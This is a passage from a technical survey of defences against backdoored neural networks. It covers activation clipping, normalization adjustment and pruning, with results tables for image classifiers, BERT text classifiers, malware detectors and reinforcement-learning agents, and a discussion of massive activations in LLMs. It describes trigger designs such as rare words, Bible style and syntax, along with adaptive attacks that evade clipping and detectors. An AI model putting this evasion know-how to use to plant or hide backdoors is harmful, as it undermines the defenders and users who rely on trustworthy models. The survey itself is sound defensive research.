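where μ moves the distribution, σ rescales it, and ω and ν are upper and lower limits. BNA learns these numbers by dividing the range of values into small intervals and reducing the difference between the shares of clean and triggered images in each. In the ResNet-18 experiments, it adjusts fewer than 10,000 numbers and leaves the 11 million trained weights alone.

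The corrected network would misclassify many clean images, since subtracting 6 from a clean value of 0 leaves −6. The defender therefore keeps the original network and uses its answer unless that answer is the suspected target class. In that case, the corrected network also classifies the image. If the two disagree, BNA treats the image as triggered and returns the corrected network's answer.

Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified network with two classes, normally distributed inputs and one hidden layer with no ReLU. If the trigger adds ε to an average image of the source class and doesn't change the spread, the correction replaces each stored BN mean m with

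m + w·ε,

where w contains the channel's weights. The layer then subtracts exactly what the trigger added. They prove that the share of triggered inputs classified correctly rises steadily as the stored values move from the original ones to the corrected ones. The proof requires the network to be right more than half the time on each class and the attack to work more than half the time. It doesn't cover deep networks with ReLU, where the trigger's effect on a channel can vary from image to image.

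With 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, they measured the following changes, in percent. They call recovered accuracy (PACC) source inference accuracy.

| Attack | ACC | ASR | PACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.22 → 90.32 | 95.73 → 1.39 | 3.97 → 88.35 |
| Chessboard | 91.35 → 90.72 | 96.85 → 1.27 | 2.93 → 87.87 |
| WaNet | 90.32 → 89.45 | 91.53 → 0.41 | 7.72 → 85.30 |
| Clean-label | 90.62 → 89.67 | 93.04 → 5.94 | 6.67 → 80.57 |
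| Blended | 92.64 → 89.42 | 97.31 → 12.83 | 2.54 → 62.52 |
| SIG | 92.66 → 87.16 | 99.91 → 1.58 | 0.08 → 33.57 |

The chessboard result matters because this trigger raises each channel only slightly, and MMAC didn't reliably stop it. BNA can reverse many small changes at once, so it doesn't depend on any one channel standing out. ANP, a pruning method, left an ASR of 33.51%.

After correction, the network attacked with SIG almost never gives the attacker's answer, but it still misclassifies about two-thirds of the triggered images. The blended attack, which here uses the Hello Kitty picture, also has a low PACC. Both triggers cover the whole image with a strong pattern, which may hide some of the original features or be hard for the detector to estimate.

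BNA's errors on clean images fall mostly in the target class. With a BadNets backdoor, it correctly flagged 98.72% of triggered images but also flagged 13.90% of clean images from the target class. If the target class is "truck", the user will get a wrong answer for about one truck in seven.

Li and colleagues also tested BNA against an attack that reduces the difference between clean and triggered activations during training. BNA lowered the attack's ASR from 99.78% to 0.72% and produced a PACC of 84.96%. BNA reduced the total difference between the distributions by only about 65%, so it doesn't have to match them perfectly to be effective.

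### Defenses from 2025 and 2026

BNA uses one estimated trigger in place of the real one, and recent results suggest that this can fail. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tests a defender who has recovered the original trigger exactly and retrains the network to ignore it. The retraining usually lowers that trigger's ASR to about the level of random guessing. However, it doesn't fully remove the backdoor created by the input-aware attack, probably because each image has its own trigger. BNA adjusts distributions and doesn't retrain the weights, so it may behave differently, but Li and colleagues didn't test it on this attack.

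Some newer defenses also compare clean and triggered activations, but they use the direction of the difference across many channels. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) describes one such defense, PGBD, which repairs a trained network by penalizing movement toward the target class in activation space. Such a direction can combine small changes in many channels, which EP and BNP would miss because they examine each channel separately.

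Zhang and colleagues found that CLP worked poorly on a backdoored pre-trained encoder, and they doubt that a defender can reliably predict where a backdoor will appear. They propose looking for the parts of the data and network most likely to be clean and training a new classifier from those. Clean features vary less between attacks than triggers do, and the defender needs to identify only a few of them to begin.

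## Language models, malware classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents

Clipping activations in a language model raises problems that don't come up in convolutional image classifiers. Most language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers called a hidden state. A series of blocks updates the hidden states. Each block has an attention step, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The block adds the results to the hidden states it received.

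No ReLU follows this addition, so a hidden state can contain large negative as well as large positive values. A defender therefore needs both a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, as in the image networks with LeakyReLU. Transformers also usually use layer normalization, or the simpler RMSNorm, instead of batch normalization. Both rescale each token using only its current values and store no averages from training, so BNP would have nothing to compare with the clean set.

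In a language model, a rare word or a fixed sentence can serve as a trigger, much like a patch on an image. But an attacker can also use a grammatical structure or a writing style as the trigger, and rewrite each text to fit it. Two triggered texts may then have no words in common, and deleting suspicious words won't remove the trigger.

### BadActs: clipping a text classifier from both sides

*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defends text classifiers with a method that closely resembles MM-BM. The method first checks whether an input looks abnormal and, if so, clips its activations. Yi, Chen and colleagues tested it on BERT-base, a transformer with 110 million parameters and 12 blocks. Each block has 768 outputs, for a total of 9,216 neurons.

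To find abnormal inputs, it runs the clean set through the network and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron after each block. For a new text, it calculates the share of neurons whose activation r satisfies

μ − 3σ ≤ r ≤ μ + 3σ.

If the clean activations follow a normal distribution, about 25 of the 9,216 neurons will be outside this range on an ordinary text, which gives a score of 0.997. If a trigger pushes another 100 neurons outside, the score falls to about 0.986. The score doesn't depend on how far outside the range a neuron is, so one neuron 50 standard deviations from its mean would lower it by only 1/9,216. The test is therefore better at finding triggers that disturb many neurons than triggers that work through one.

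Yi and colleagues set the threshold so that 20% of the clean set falls below it and is wrongly flagged. This many false alarms are acceptable because BadActs clips the abnormal activations of flagged texts instead of rejecting the texts. Each neuron's activation is limited to an interval from z_low to z_up.

These intervals are not the three-standard-deviation ranges used for detection. BadActs learns them by minimizing

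E(Z) + λ Σₗ ‖zₗ_up − zₗ_low‖,

where E(Z) is the logit error from MM-BM and the second term is the total width of the intervals in all the blocks. As in MM-BM, accuracy on the clean set limits how far they can shrink. It may fall by 3%, for example.

### Results for words, sentences, styles and syntax

Yi and colleagues used four datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), YELP (business reviews), HSOL (toxic and harmless posts) and AG News (news topics). The clean sets contained between 1,000 and 12,000 texts. In each case, they poisoned 20% of the training data with one of four triggers:

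- a rare string such as "cf" or "mn"
- a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie
- the style of the Bible
- a subordinate clause followed by a main clause, as in "when the film ends, the audience leaves"

The table gives the ASR in percent before and after BadActs.

| Dataset | Rare word | Sentence | Bible style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100.00 → 18.86 | 100.00 → 31.25 | 89.91 → 57.68 | 95.07 → 48.79 |
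| YELP | 100.00 → 6.60 | 100.00 → 19.25 | 91.74 → 27.12 | 100.00 → 31.25 |
| HSOL | 99.91 → 6.19 | 100.00 → 9.98 | 86.00 → 47.30 | 99.03 → 46.34 |
| AG News | 100.00 → 7.89 | 100.00 → 1.53 | 93.07 → 10.51 | 99.81 → 11.84 |
| Average | 99.98 → 9.89 | 100.00 → 15.50 | 90.18 → 35.65 | 98.48 → 34.56 |

(The paper prints 51.21% for syntax on SST-2, but that is the PACC. With two classes, the ASR and PACC must add up to 100%, and the paper's own average also implies 48.79%.)

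Average clean accuracy fell only from 93.47% to 93.10%. But the average attack success rate for the style and syntax triggers was about 35%, which is much worse than most of the results for image classifiers.

Some of the errors that remain after BadActs occur because rewriting a text to add a trigger can hide its meaning. On HSOL, a network with no backdoor labels 39.66% of toxic posts as harmless once they have the syntax trigger's structure. The backdoored network does so for 46.34% after BadActs, so the backdoor adds only about seven points. BadActs fails more clearly against the Bible-style trigger on SST-2, where the repaired network misclassifies 57.68% of the rewritten reviews, compared with 19.63% for a network with no backdoor.

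Most of these errors occur because the intervals let the trigger through, not because BadActs fails to flag the text. When Yi and colleagues clipped every input, flagged or not, the average attack success rate fell only from 23.90% to 22.31%, while clean accuracy fell to 90.71%. Ordinary texts also contain subordinate clauses, so the clean intervals may have to allow many of the activations that the syntax trigger produces.

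BadActs still did far better than two defenses that delete suspicious words. With those defenses, the style and syntax triggers had an attack success rate of at least 86.95% on every dataset.

The detection step has an average AUROC of 95.80%, which means that it rates a random triggered text as more abnormal than a random clean one about 96% of the time. On SST-2, the AUROC is 98.77% for the rare-word trigger but 87.37% for the Bible-style trigger. These results are good evidence that triggers push many of BERT's neurons outside their usual ranges, but not that any of those activations are enormous.

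Yi and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the network to keep clean and triggered activations close together. With clipping on every SST-2 input, this training lowered the PACC from 81.14% to 75.00% for the rare-word trigger and from 57.24% to 43.64% for the syntactic trigger. They call the drop moderate, but the ASR for the syntactic trigger rose from 42.76% to 56.36%. The training brought clean and triggered activations much closer together overall, although some neurons' activations remained far from their clean distributions.

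### Extreme activations in healthy language models

A large language model can have extreme activations without any backdoor. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a "massive activation" as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the hidden states after each block are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. The massive values always appear at the same two positions in a token's list of numbers, and only on the first token and the first period or line break. They average +2,556.8 at one position and −1,507.0 at the other.

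Setting these four massive activations to zero where they first appear reduced the model's average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. When Sun and colleagues instead replaced the massive activations with their averages over many texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these values but doesn't use them to tell one text from another. They work like constants stored in its activations instead of its weights.

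This is why a fixed bound can damage a healthy language model. In LLaMA2-13B, one position averages −1,277.5 on the first token. Suppose a defender measures this position over texts of 4,096 tokens and finds values near zero on all the other tokens. The mean is then about −0.3 and the standard deviation about 20. A lower limit three standard deviations below the mean would be about −60, which would cut the massive activation to a twentieth of its normal size in every text. Sun and colleagues didn't test that limit. However, setting this model's massive activations to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A value of 5 corresponds to guessing among five equally likely tokens.)

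Learning the bounds from clean logits, as BadActs does, should avoid this damage because clipping the massive activation would change the logits. But if the same interval applies to every token, it has to extend to about −1,277. A trigger could then lower the value on a later token from 0 to −500 without being clipped. Separate intervals for the first token and the rest would prevent this in LLaMA2-13B, but they would be harder to set up in models such as Mixtral-8x7B, where words like "and" and "of" can also have massive activations.

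Not every model depends on massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Setting the massive activations to zero raised the perplexity of Mistral-7B from 4.99 to about 26 million and that of Gemma-3-4B from 6.88 to 172.25. Perplexity rose only from 5.49 to 5.52 for Gemma-3-12B and from 6.08 to 6.23 for Phi-4. They found no reliable way to predict which models would fail.

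Where the defender intervenes also matters. A feed-forward network ends by multiplying an intermediate list of numbers by a matrix. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports that setting the massive activations to zero after this multiplication raised LLaMA3.1-8B's perplexity from 6.941 to 21,601. Setting the extreme values to zero just before the multiplication raised it only to 7.147, even though this also stopped the massive activations from forming. Normalization may explain the difference. A massive activation makes a token's other values very small after RMSNorm, so if a defender deletes only the massive ones, the remaining values become much larger than those the next block normally receives. Intervening earlier removes everything that the extreme intermediate value would have added to the token.

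Milder limits can slightly improve performance. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked some of the numbers that attention receives from the token with massive activations, but left the hidden state itself unchanged. This raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.43% to about 64.9%. *SASQ* (2025), a paper on storing activations at lower precision, reports that clamping activations with trained scaling factors reduced perplexity in LLaMA-1-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. Neither experiment involved a backdoor.

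### Large values, directions and attention patterns

Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by training language models in the style of a 7B Llama model with different kinds of normalization. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

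| Normalization | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each step | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Before and after each step | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| After each step, and on attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh, which squashes each value separately | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |

The models with much smaller activations predict text just as well and still have attention sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports attention sinks without massive activations, so an unusual attention pattern is not evidence of extreme activations. Massive activations are useful in LLaMA2, but that does not mean every language model must have them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations are a side effect of normalizing only before each step. The massive values turn different tokens into nearly the same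 vector after normalization, and the model uses that vector as a stored constant.

A massive activation can also start from a fairly moderate value in a particular position. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B to one input of an early feed-forward network. On the first token, input 894 had a value of 8.807 while all the others were below 2 in magnitude, and the output reached about 400. When they gave the network random numbers, the output contained massive activations if the largest number was in position 894, but not if it was in position 0 or 1742. They derived that the output grows roughly with the square of this input once the input is large, and found similar inputs in all six models they examined. A value's effect therefore depends on the weights that multiply it as well as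 on its size.

Activations can be unusual along some direction even when each one is normal on its own. Suppose two neurons both range from −2 to 2 on clean texts and always have nearly equal values. A trigger that sets one to 1 and the other to −1 keeps each well within its usual range, so BadActs would neither count nor clip them. A defender who checked the difference between the two neurons would notice the change. The 2026 paper on vision-language models that used CLP as a comparison repairs those models by removing directions, which could work against a backdoor of this kind.

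BadActs shows that clipping can weaken backdoors in a small transformer that chooses between two or four classes. The experiments on massive activations used much larger models without backdoors. Together, these results don't establish whether a backdoor in a current generative model depends on extreme activation values, or whether clipping would remove it without damaging the model.

### Malware classifiers

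*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that decide whether a program is malware from a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests. In one attack, the trigger is a combination of feature values consistent with harmless programs, and it is meant to make the network classify malware as benign.

They selected the 20% of neurons in each layer that mattered most to the backdoor, using the same sensitivity measure as Zheng and colleagues. Adding the trigger to malware hardly changed the activations in a network without a backdoor, but it shifted them in the backdoored network, and the shift grew from layer to layer.

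The PBP repair uses the network's stored batch-normalization statistics to find the weights that seem most important to the backdoor. It then adds a little noise to the network and fine-tunes it on clean data, reversing the updates to those weights at every other step. It does no clipping. On Windows programs, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from about 99% to between 15.44% and 17.83%, depending on the poisoning rate. On Android apps, it left an ASR of between 0.89% and 13.26%. The abstract's figure of "almost 0%" fits only the best of these results. Clean accuracy fell from around 99% to 96.4–96.9%, so the repaired networks make roughly two to four times as many mistakes on ordinary programs.

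### Reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) gave such agents backdoors whose triggers look like normal parts of the environment. In the video game Breakout, the trigger was a missing tile in the wall. An earlier defense that filters unusual patterns out of the screen image could remove a white square in the corner, but it could not filter out the missing tile.

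In the main experiment, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. When the lava squares form a cross, the backdoored agent walks into them. Without this trigger, it does as well as a normal agent, succeeding in about 95% of episodes.

To detect the trigger, Vyas and colleagues recorded the range of each neuron's activations over 10,000 clean episodes. They then flagged any episode in which too many neurons went outside chosen limits. The best limits were the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Wider limits, such as the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, worked less well. This suggests that much of the signal came from many slightly unusual activations, because the wider limits would still have caught extreme ones.

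The 92% figure is probably optimistic. Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of limits with 80 thresholds each and reported the best result, but a real defender would have no triggered episodes to guide that choice. They also didn't try clipping. Clipping at the 2nd and 98th percentiles would change about 4% of each neuron's activations in clean episodes, and they didn't measure how well the agent would perform with those changes.

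## Backdoors with small activation changes

The global chessboard trigger is the clearest case of a backdoor that clipping doesn't reliably remove. The pattern changes pixels by only 3/255 and raises the highest activations slightly, much less than BadNets does. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues also found that the bounds learned from clean images and from triggered images were much closer together for the chessboard than for BadNets. Any bound high enough for clean images therefore lets most of the chessboard's effect through.

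The chessboard trigger has an L2 norm of about 0.46, similar to the norm of about 0.51 for another trigger in the same experiments, which raises a single pixel by 75/255 in all three colors. With 20 clean images per class, MM-BM reduced the single-pixel trigger's ASR from 91.3% to 9.0%, but the chessboard's only from 99.9% to 99.5%.

The two triggers differ in how much of each a single filter covers. A 3-by-3 filter in the first layer covers the whole single-pixel trigger, so its output can change by up to 0.51 times the length of its weight vector. The same filter covers at most five of the chessboard's brightened pixels, whose combined length is 0.046, so its output can change by only an eleventh as much. The chessboard makes up for this by changing the filter's output at every position in the image. Later layers could combine these small changes into one very large activation, but the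 measurements suggest that they mostly don't.

Wang and colleagues later compared seven defenses against the chessboard on CIFAR-10. The table shows averages in percent.

| Defense | Clean images per class | ASR | PACC | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.26 | 0.59 | 91.26 |
| MM-BM | 50 | 81.77 | 14.19 | 88.48 |
| MMAC | 50 | 26.19 | 52.12 | 87.92 |
| MMDF | 50 | 0.45 | 67.35 | 89.12 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 3.16 | 84.59 | 89.62 |
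| NAD | 200 | 2.92 | 79.88 | 81.28 |
| Fine-pruning | 500 | 55.53 | 19.25 | 90.73 |
| Neural Cleanse, with retraining | 500 | 63.72 | 31.98 | 88.49 |

With MMAC, the ASR averages 26.19% but varies widely between networks. The standard deviation is 36.49 points, which is possible only if at least one network kept an ASR above 60% while most of the others had a much lower one.

I-BAU, which retrains the weights, did much better than either form of clipping. BNA, which shifts activations back toward their clean distribution, also worked well in separate experiments. The chessboard backdoor is therefore hard to remove with upper bounds on activations, but not especially hard to remove in general.

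More clean images may not solve the problem. With 500 clean images per class, *MM-BD* also reports ASRs for the chessboard trigger of 55.2% with one source class and 53.1% with nine. The table labels these results MM-BM, but the text seems to describe them as clipping followed by fine-pruning. If so, the same applies to the ASRs of 1.2% to 2.4% for the other triggers with 500 images. Fine-pruning alone left chessboard ASRs of 31.9% and 52.4%, respectively, so adding clipping did not lower them.

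### Other datasets and source classes

Clipping also has trouble removing the chessboard backdoor on other datasets. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, Wang and colleagues found that after MM-BM, the ASR was 78.2% for the chessboard and 1.5% for a blended patch. On CIFAR-100, the chessboard's average ASR was 26.60% after MMAC and 6.85% after MMDF.

MMDF had its worst average on GTSRB, where the chessboard's ASR was 17.95% over five networks, with a standard deviation of 31.03 points. For these figures to hold, at least one network's ASR must be above 60%, so the other four average at most about 7%. MMDF probably worked on four of the networks and failed on the fifth.

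The number of source classes also affects how well the defenses work. When the trigger worked on only one CIFAR-10 class, Wang and colleagues measured an average ASR of 57.96% after MMAC and 4.56% after MMDF. In the all-to-all version, where the trigger moves every image to the next class, MMAC reduced the ASR from 89.64% to 2.42%, and MMDF reduced it to 9.95%. The pixels change in the same way in both versions, so the size of a trigger's activations can't depend only on how faint the trigger is. It probably also depends on what the network has to learn to do with the trigger. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

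### Why comparing two networks helps

Clipping alone works only if it removes the target class's entire lead. MMDF compares the original network's margin with the clipped network's, so it only requires the lead to shrink more than it does on clean images.

Suppose 20 channels feed the truck score, each with a weight of 1, and clean images raise each channel to at most 1. A chessboard trigger raises them all to 1.2, which gives truck a score of 24 against 16 for dog. A bound of 1 on these channels cuts the truck score to 20, which is still the highest, so the clipped network gives the attacker's answer. But the margin has fallen from 8 to 4. This drop of 4 is well above the threshold of about 1.53 in the earlier example, so MMDF flags the image, rules out truck and answers "dog".

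The comparison still works only if some activations exceed the bounds. If the 20 channels had stayed at 1, truck would have won by 20 to 16 in both networks and the drop would have been zero, as in the example with five channels below their bounds. MMDF's success on the chessboard trigger is therefore evidence that the trigger pushes activations above the learned bounds, even if only slightly.

MMDF's very low ASR also overstates how well it repairs predictions. The original networks assign 99.26% of triggered images to the target class, and MMDF never gives a flagged image the class the original network predicted. Its ASR of 0.45% therefore means it flagged at least 98.8% of the triggered images, so detection works very well. But MMDF assigns only 67.35% of triggered images to their true class. Another 32.2%, or about 2,900 of 9,000 images, end up in a wrong class other than the target.

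### Attackers who penalize large activations

Wang and colleagues also tested their defenses against an attacker who knows how the defenses work and controls the whole training process. This attacker trains the network with a penalty on triggered activations that exceed the clean bounds. The test used a BadNets patch and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The ASR without a defense was 100% at every penalty strength.

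| Penalty weight | ACC, no defense | ASR after MMAC | ASR after MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.03 | 2.48 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 88.68 | 15.76 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 82.33 | 39.40 | 5.57 |
| 10 | 77.77 | 53.08 | 2.28 |

At the strongest penalty, about half of the triggered images get past MMAC, while MMDF still stops nearly all of them. The penalty also lowers the network's clean accuracy to 77.77%, about 14 points below that of an ordinary BadNets network. Wang and colleagues note that a backdoor attack is usually considered unsuccessful if clean accuracy is abnormally low.

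The attack is harder to dismiss at a penalty weight of 1. The ASR after MMAC is already 15.76%, and the network loses about three points of accuracy, which a user might not notice without a clean network for comparison.

The test covers only one type of trigger and one training method. The table has a single figure for each setting, and MMDF's ASR is higher at a weight of 5 than at 10, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The penalty targets the size of activations, not the drop in margin that MMDF measures, so an attacker who trained against that drop directly might do better. The loss of accuracy may also differ with other training methods.

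### Large margins without large activations

*MM-BD* detects backdoors from a network's outputs rather than its internal activations. For each class, it searches for the input with the largest margin, and it reports a backdoor if one class's largest margin is far above the others. On CIFAR-10 networks with the chessboard backdoor, Wang and colleagues detected the backdoor and its target class in 90.0% of networks with nine source classes and 86.7% of those with one. The method also wrongly reported a backdoor in 13.3% of clean networks. The chessboard thus produces an unusually large margin at the output without very large activations in individual channels.

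Mitigation can also work when detection fails. In another test, the attacker fine-tuned the network to reduce the target class's largest margin. At the strongest of three settings, the detector no longer found the backdoor, though both ASR and clean accuracy fell somewhat. MM-BM still repaired these networks, with an average ASR of 2.3% and a clean accuracy of 85.8% over all three settings. Reducing the margin evidently didn't remove the high activations that the backdoor needed.

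This attack is also slow. One round of fine-tuning took 62 minutes, while training the network from scratch took 35 minutes. A stronger version, which also raises the other classes' margins, escaped detection with an ASR of 96.04% and a clean accuracy of 88.75%, but Wang and colleagues give no clipping result for it.

### Independent tests by poisoning rate and architecture

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who designed the defense. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 11,492 combinations of attack and defense, with four datasets, four architectures and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Their 32 defenses include CLP, EP and BNP, but none of them clips activations. The closest thing to an outside test of clipping is by Xu, Gu and Sakurai, who found that MM-BM did worse against BadNets at higher poisoning rates.

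The ASR after CLP, which prunes channels with unusually large weights, generally rose with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that more neurons take part in the backdoor at higher rates, so it is harder to prune them all without losing accuracy. This fits the 64-channel example, where CLP misses a backdoor spread over 16 channels. Wu and colleagues also report that ANP pruned 328 neurons for the SIG attack at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%.

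However, the ASR without any defense also rises with the poisoning rate, so part of the trend may only be due to stronger attacks. For the clean-label attack, Zheng and colleagues found the opposite trend, with a higher ASR after CLP at 1% poisoning than at 10%. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), a paper on a different kind of repair, describes low poisoning rates as a long-standing difficulty for defenses. The effect of the poisoning rate probably depends on the attack and the defense.

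EP and BNP gave mixed results in BackdoorBench. Both look for channels where triggered images have a different distribution of values, and Wu and colleagues think these distributions vary a lot with the trigger and the poisoning rate. The earlier KL divergence calculation predicts this for BNP, since rare triggered images hardly change the stored statistics.

The architecture also limits where EP and BNP work, because both rely on batch normalization, and two of the four architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, normally use layer normalization. To compare how backdoors behave in different networks, Wu and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and triggered images and found the images that activated each neuron most. They calculated the share of triggered images among those images for each neuron, and used the highest share in a layer as that layer's score.

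The scores were fairly stable in ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt, which have shortcuts between layers. In VGG19, which has none, they varied widely between attacks and datasets and were sometimes very low even in the last layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may amplify a backdoor's activations. But several attacks also had a lower ASR on VGG19, so a low score may just indicate a weak backdoor.

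The score depends only on the order of the values, so a high score doesn't require extreme activations either. If a neuron's activation never exceeds 2.0 on clean images and reaches 2.1 on every triggered image, the score is 100%.

### CLP against twelve attacks

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CLP against twelve existing attacks at a default poisoning rate of 5%. The attacks include AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation; BppAttack, which reduces the number of colors in the image; SSDT, which varies its trigger and works only on chosen source classes; and DFBA, which changes a finished network's weights directly. The table shows the ASR before and after CLP for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and for InceptionNeXt on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes.

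| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 → 49.02 | 100.00 → 0.47 | 91.03 → 64.86 |
| Blended | 100.00 → 0.54 | 100.00 → 0.00 | 95.63 → 23.38 |
| WaNet | 99.37 → 2.12 | 99.77 → 18.14 | 99.97 → 99.78 |
| Input-aware | 97.10 → 0.74 | 99.65 → 14.63 | 99.98 → 84.49 |
| AdvDoor | 100.00 → 6.13 | 99.99 → 66.39 | 100.00 → 100.00 |
| BppAttack | 99.93 → 1.89 | 99.93 → 2.29 | 92.74 → 2.34 |
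| Narcissus | 99.64 → 97.82 | 97.18 → 97.60 | 81.28 → 86.37 |
| SSDT | 90.30 → 1.20 | 77.78 → 19.31 | 100.00 → 94.00 |
| Clean-label | 100.00 → 0.38 | – | – |
| Adap-Blend | 99.67 → 99.62 | – | – |
| DFST | 100.00 → 3.53 | – | – |
| DFBA | 100.00 → 9.57 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the success rates of nine of the twelve attacks to below 10%, which broadly supports Zheng and colleagues' results. But the average success rate was 22.7%, much higher than their 2.81%, because CLP barely affected Narcissus and Adap-Blend. Cheng and colleagues also found that CLP did little against Narcissus.

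The BadNets result is the most surprising. Zheng and colleagues reduced its ASR to 1.38% on CIFAR-10 with a small loss of accuracy. Xu, Liu and colleagues were left with 49.02%, even though clean accuracy fell by more than four points. On the input-aware attack, Xu, Liu and colleagues did much better, reaching 0.74% against Zheng and colleagues' 9.88%. The poisoning rates differ, at 5% and 10%, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences in opposite directions. CLP's effectiveness against an attack seems to depend a good deal on the particular network.

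CLP did far worse on ImageNet200, where only BppAttack's success rate ended up below 10%. The dataset and the architecture both changed, so we can't tell from the table which was responsible. The backdoors could be removed, since FT-SAM, a fine-tuning defense that reduces unusually large weights, lowered the success rate of WaNet to 0.66% and of the input-aware attack to 0.68%.

### A failed threshold or a missing signal

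A high attack success rate after pruning may only mean that the defender ranked the channels correctly but set the threshold too high, in which case lowering it would help. If the ranking uses the wrong measure, or if no small group of channels controls the backdoor, a lower threshold will mostly remove channels that the network needs.

Some failures clearly result from the choice of threshold. Wu and colleagues varied the settings of CLP and EP against BadNets and the blended attack, and found that they greatly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. *TARE* (2026) reports that ANP, a related pruning method, still left an average ASR of 51% when the defender allowed a loss of only two points of clean accuracy. Pruning a fixed 20% instead removed the backdoor from five of eight networks, with an average loss of 7.7 points of clean accuracy, but it destroyed two others.

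Those two networks show that a low ASR isn't enough to make a repair successful. A network that guesses at random also has a low ASR, because it rarely gives the attacker's answer. In the same experiments, an earlier version of ANP produced networks that counted as successful repairs despite having 10% clean accuracy.

In other cases, no threshold works. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied fine-pruning's threshold from 10% to 90% on networks that locate objects in images. The ASR fell below 50% on three of them, but only after so much pruning that the networks stopped working properly. For one family of attacks, more pruning even raised the ASR. These results rule out fine-pruning's ranking of channels by how inactive they are on clean images, but pruning in a different order might have removed the right channels.

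Xu, Liu and colleagues tested that possibility by giving the defender the trigger. They ranked channels by their trigger-activated change (TAC) and pruned those with the highest values. For all ten existing attacks in this test, they found a threshold that gave low ASR and high clean accuracy.

They tested twelve attacks in all, so these ten must include at least one of the three that CLP failed to stop on CIFAR-10 (BadNets, Narcissus and Adap-Blend). In at least one case, therefore, a removable group of channels controlled the backdoor, and CLP missed enough of them for the attack to survive. The channels could be identified by their response to the trigger, but CLP uses only the weights. CLP might have found them with a lower u, or their weights might not have stood out at all.

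Adap-Blend may be easier to detect from activations than from weights. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, UNIT, which sets a separate limit for each neuron, reduced Adap-Blend's ASR to 15.03%, compared with 99.62% after CLP here. The comparison is rough because the networks were different and UNIT had 2,500 clean images.

### Attacks without outlying channels

Xu, Liu and colleagues also built an attack meant to leave no channels that stand out, and CLP hardly affects it. On CIFAR-10, the attack's ASR after CLP was 87.89% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 86.82% at 0.5%. On ImageNet200, CLP lowered the ASR only from 94.11% to 93.83%.

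Other defenses did little better. FT-SAM, the most effective one against the twelve existing attacks, left an ASR of 80.07% on CIFAR-10 and 95.05% on ImageNet200. None of the five tested backdoor detectors flagged more than 5 of 20 networks at any poisoning rate.

The threshold is not the only cause of these failures. When Xu, Liu and colleagues pruned the channels with the highest TAC, as they had done for the ten existing attacks, clean accuracy fell as well. Even a defender who knew the trigger couldn't separate the backdoor from the network's normal function by removing whole channels.

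This attacker sacrificed little accuracy, unlike the one who penalized large activations. The undefended networks correctly classified between 93.43% and 94.36% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.76% for a network without a backdoor, so their accuracy would give a user no reason to suspect them.

The problem also affects trigger reconstruction. *BAN* (2024), an earlier paper by Xu, Liu and colleagues, found that a leading reconstruction method relied too much on backdoor features that were easy to tell apart from clean ones. Their detector, which adds noise to a network's weights to bring out a hidden backdoor, had a 9.99% higher success rate on average.

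Xu, Liu and colleagues didn't test EP, BNP or any form of clipping against their 2025 attack, so the attack's effect on activation-based defenses is unknown. TAC measures how far the trigger moves a channel's activation, not whether the activation leaves its clean range. A channel that normally varies between 0 and 0.1 would have a low TAC if the trigger raised it to 0.5, even though that is five times its usual maximum. The results show that a backdoor can work without relying on a few dominant channels, but not that all of its activations stay within their normal ranges.

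## Whether large activations cause the override

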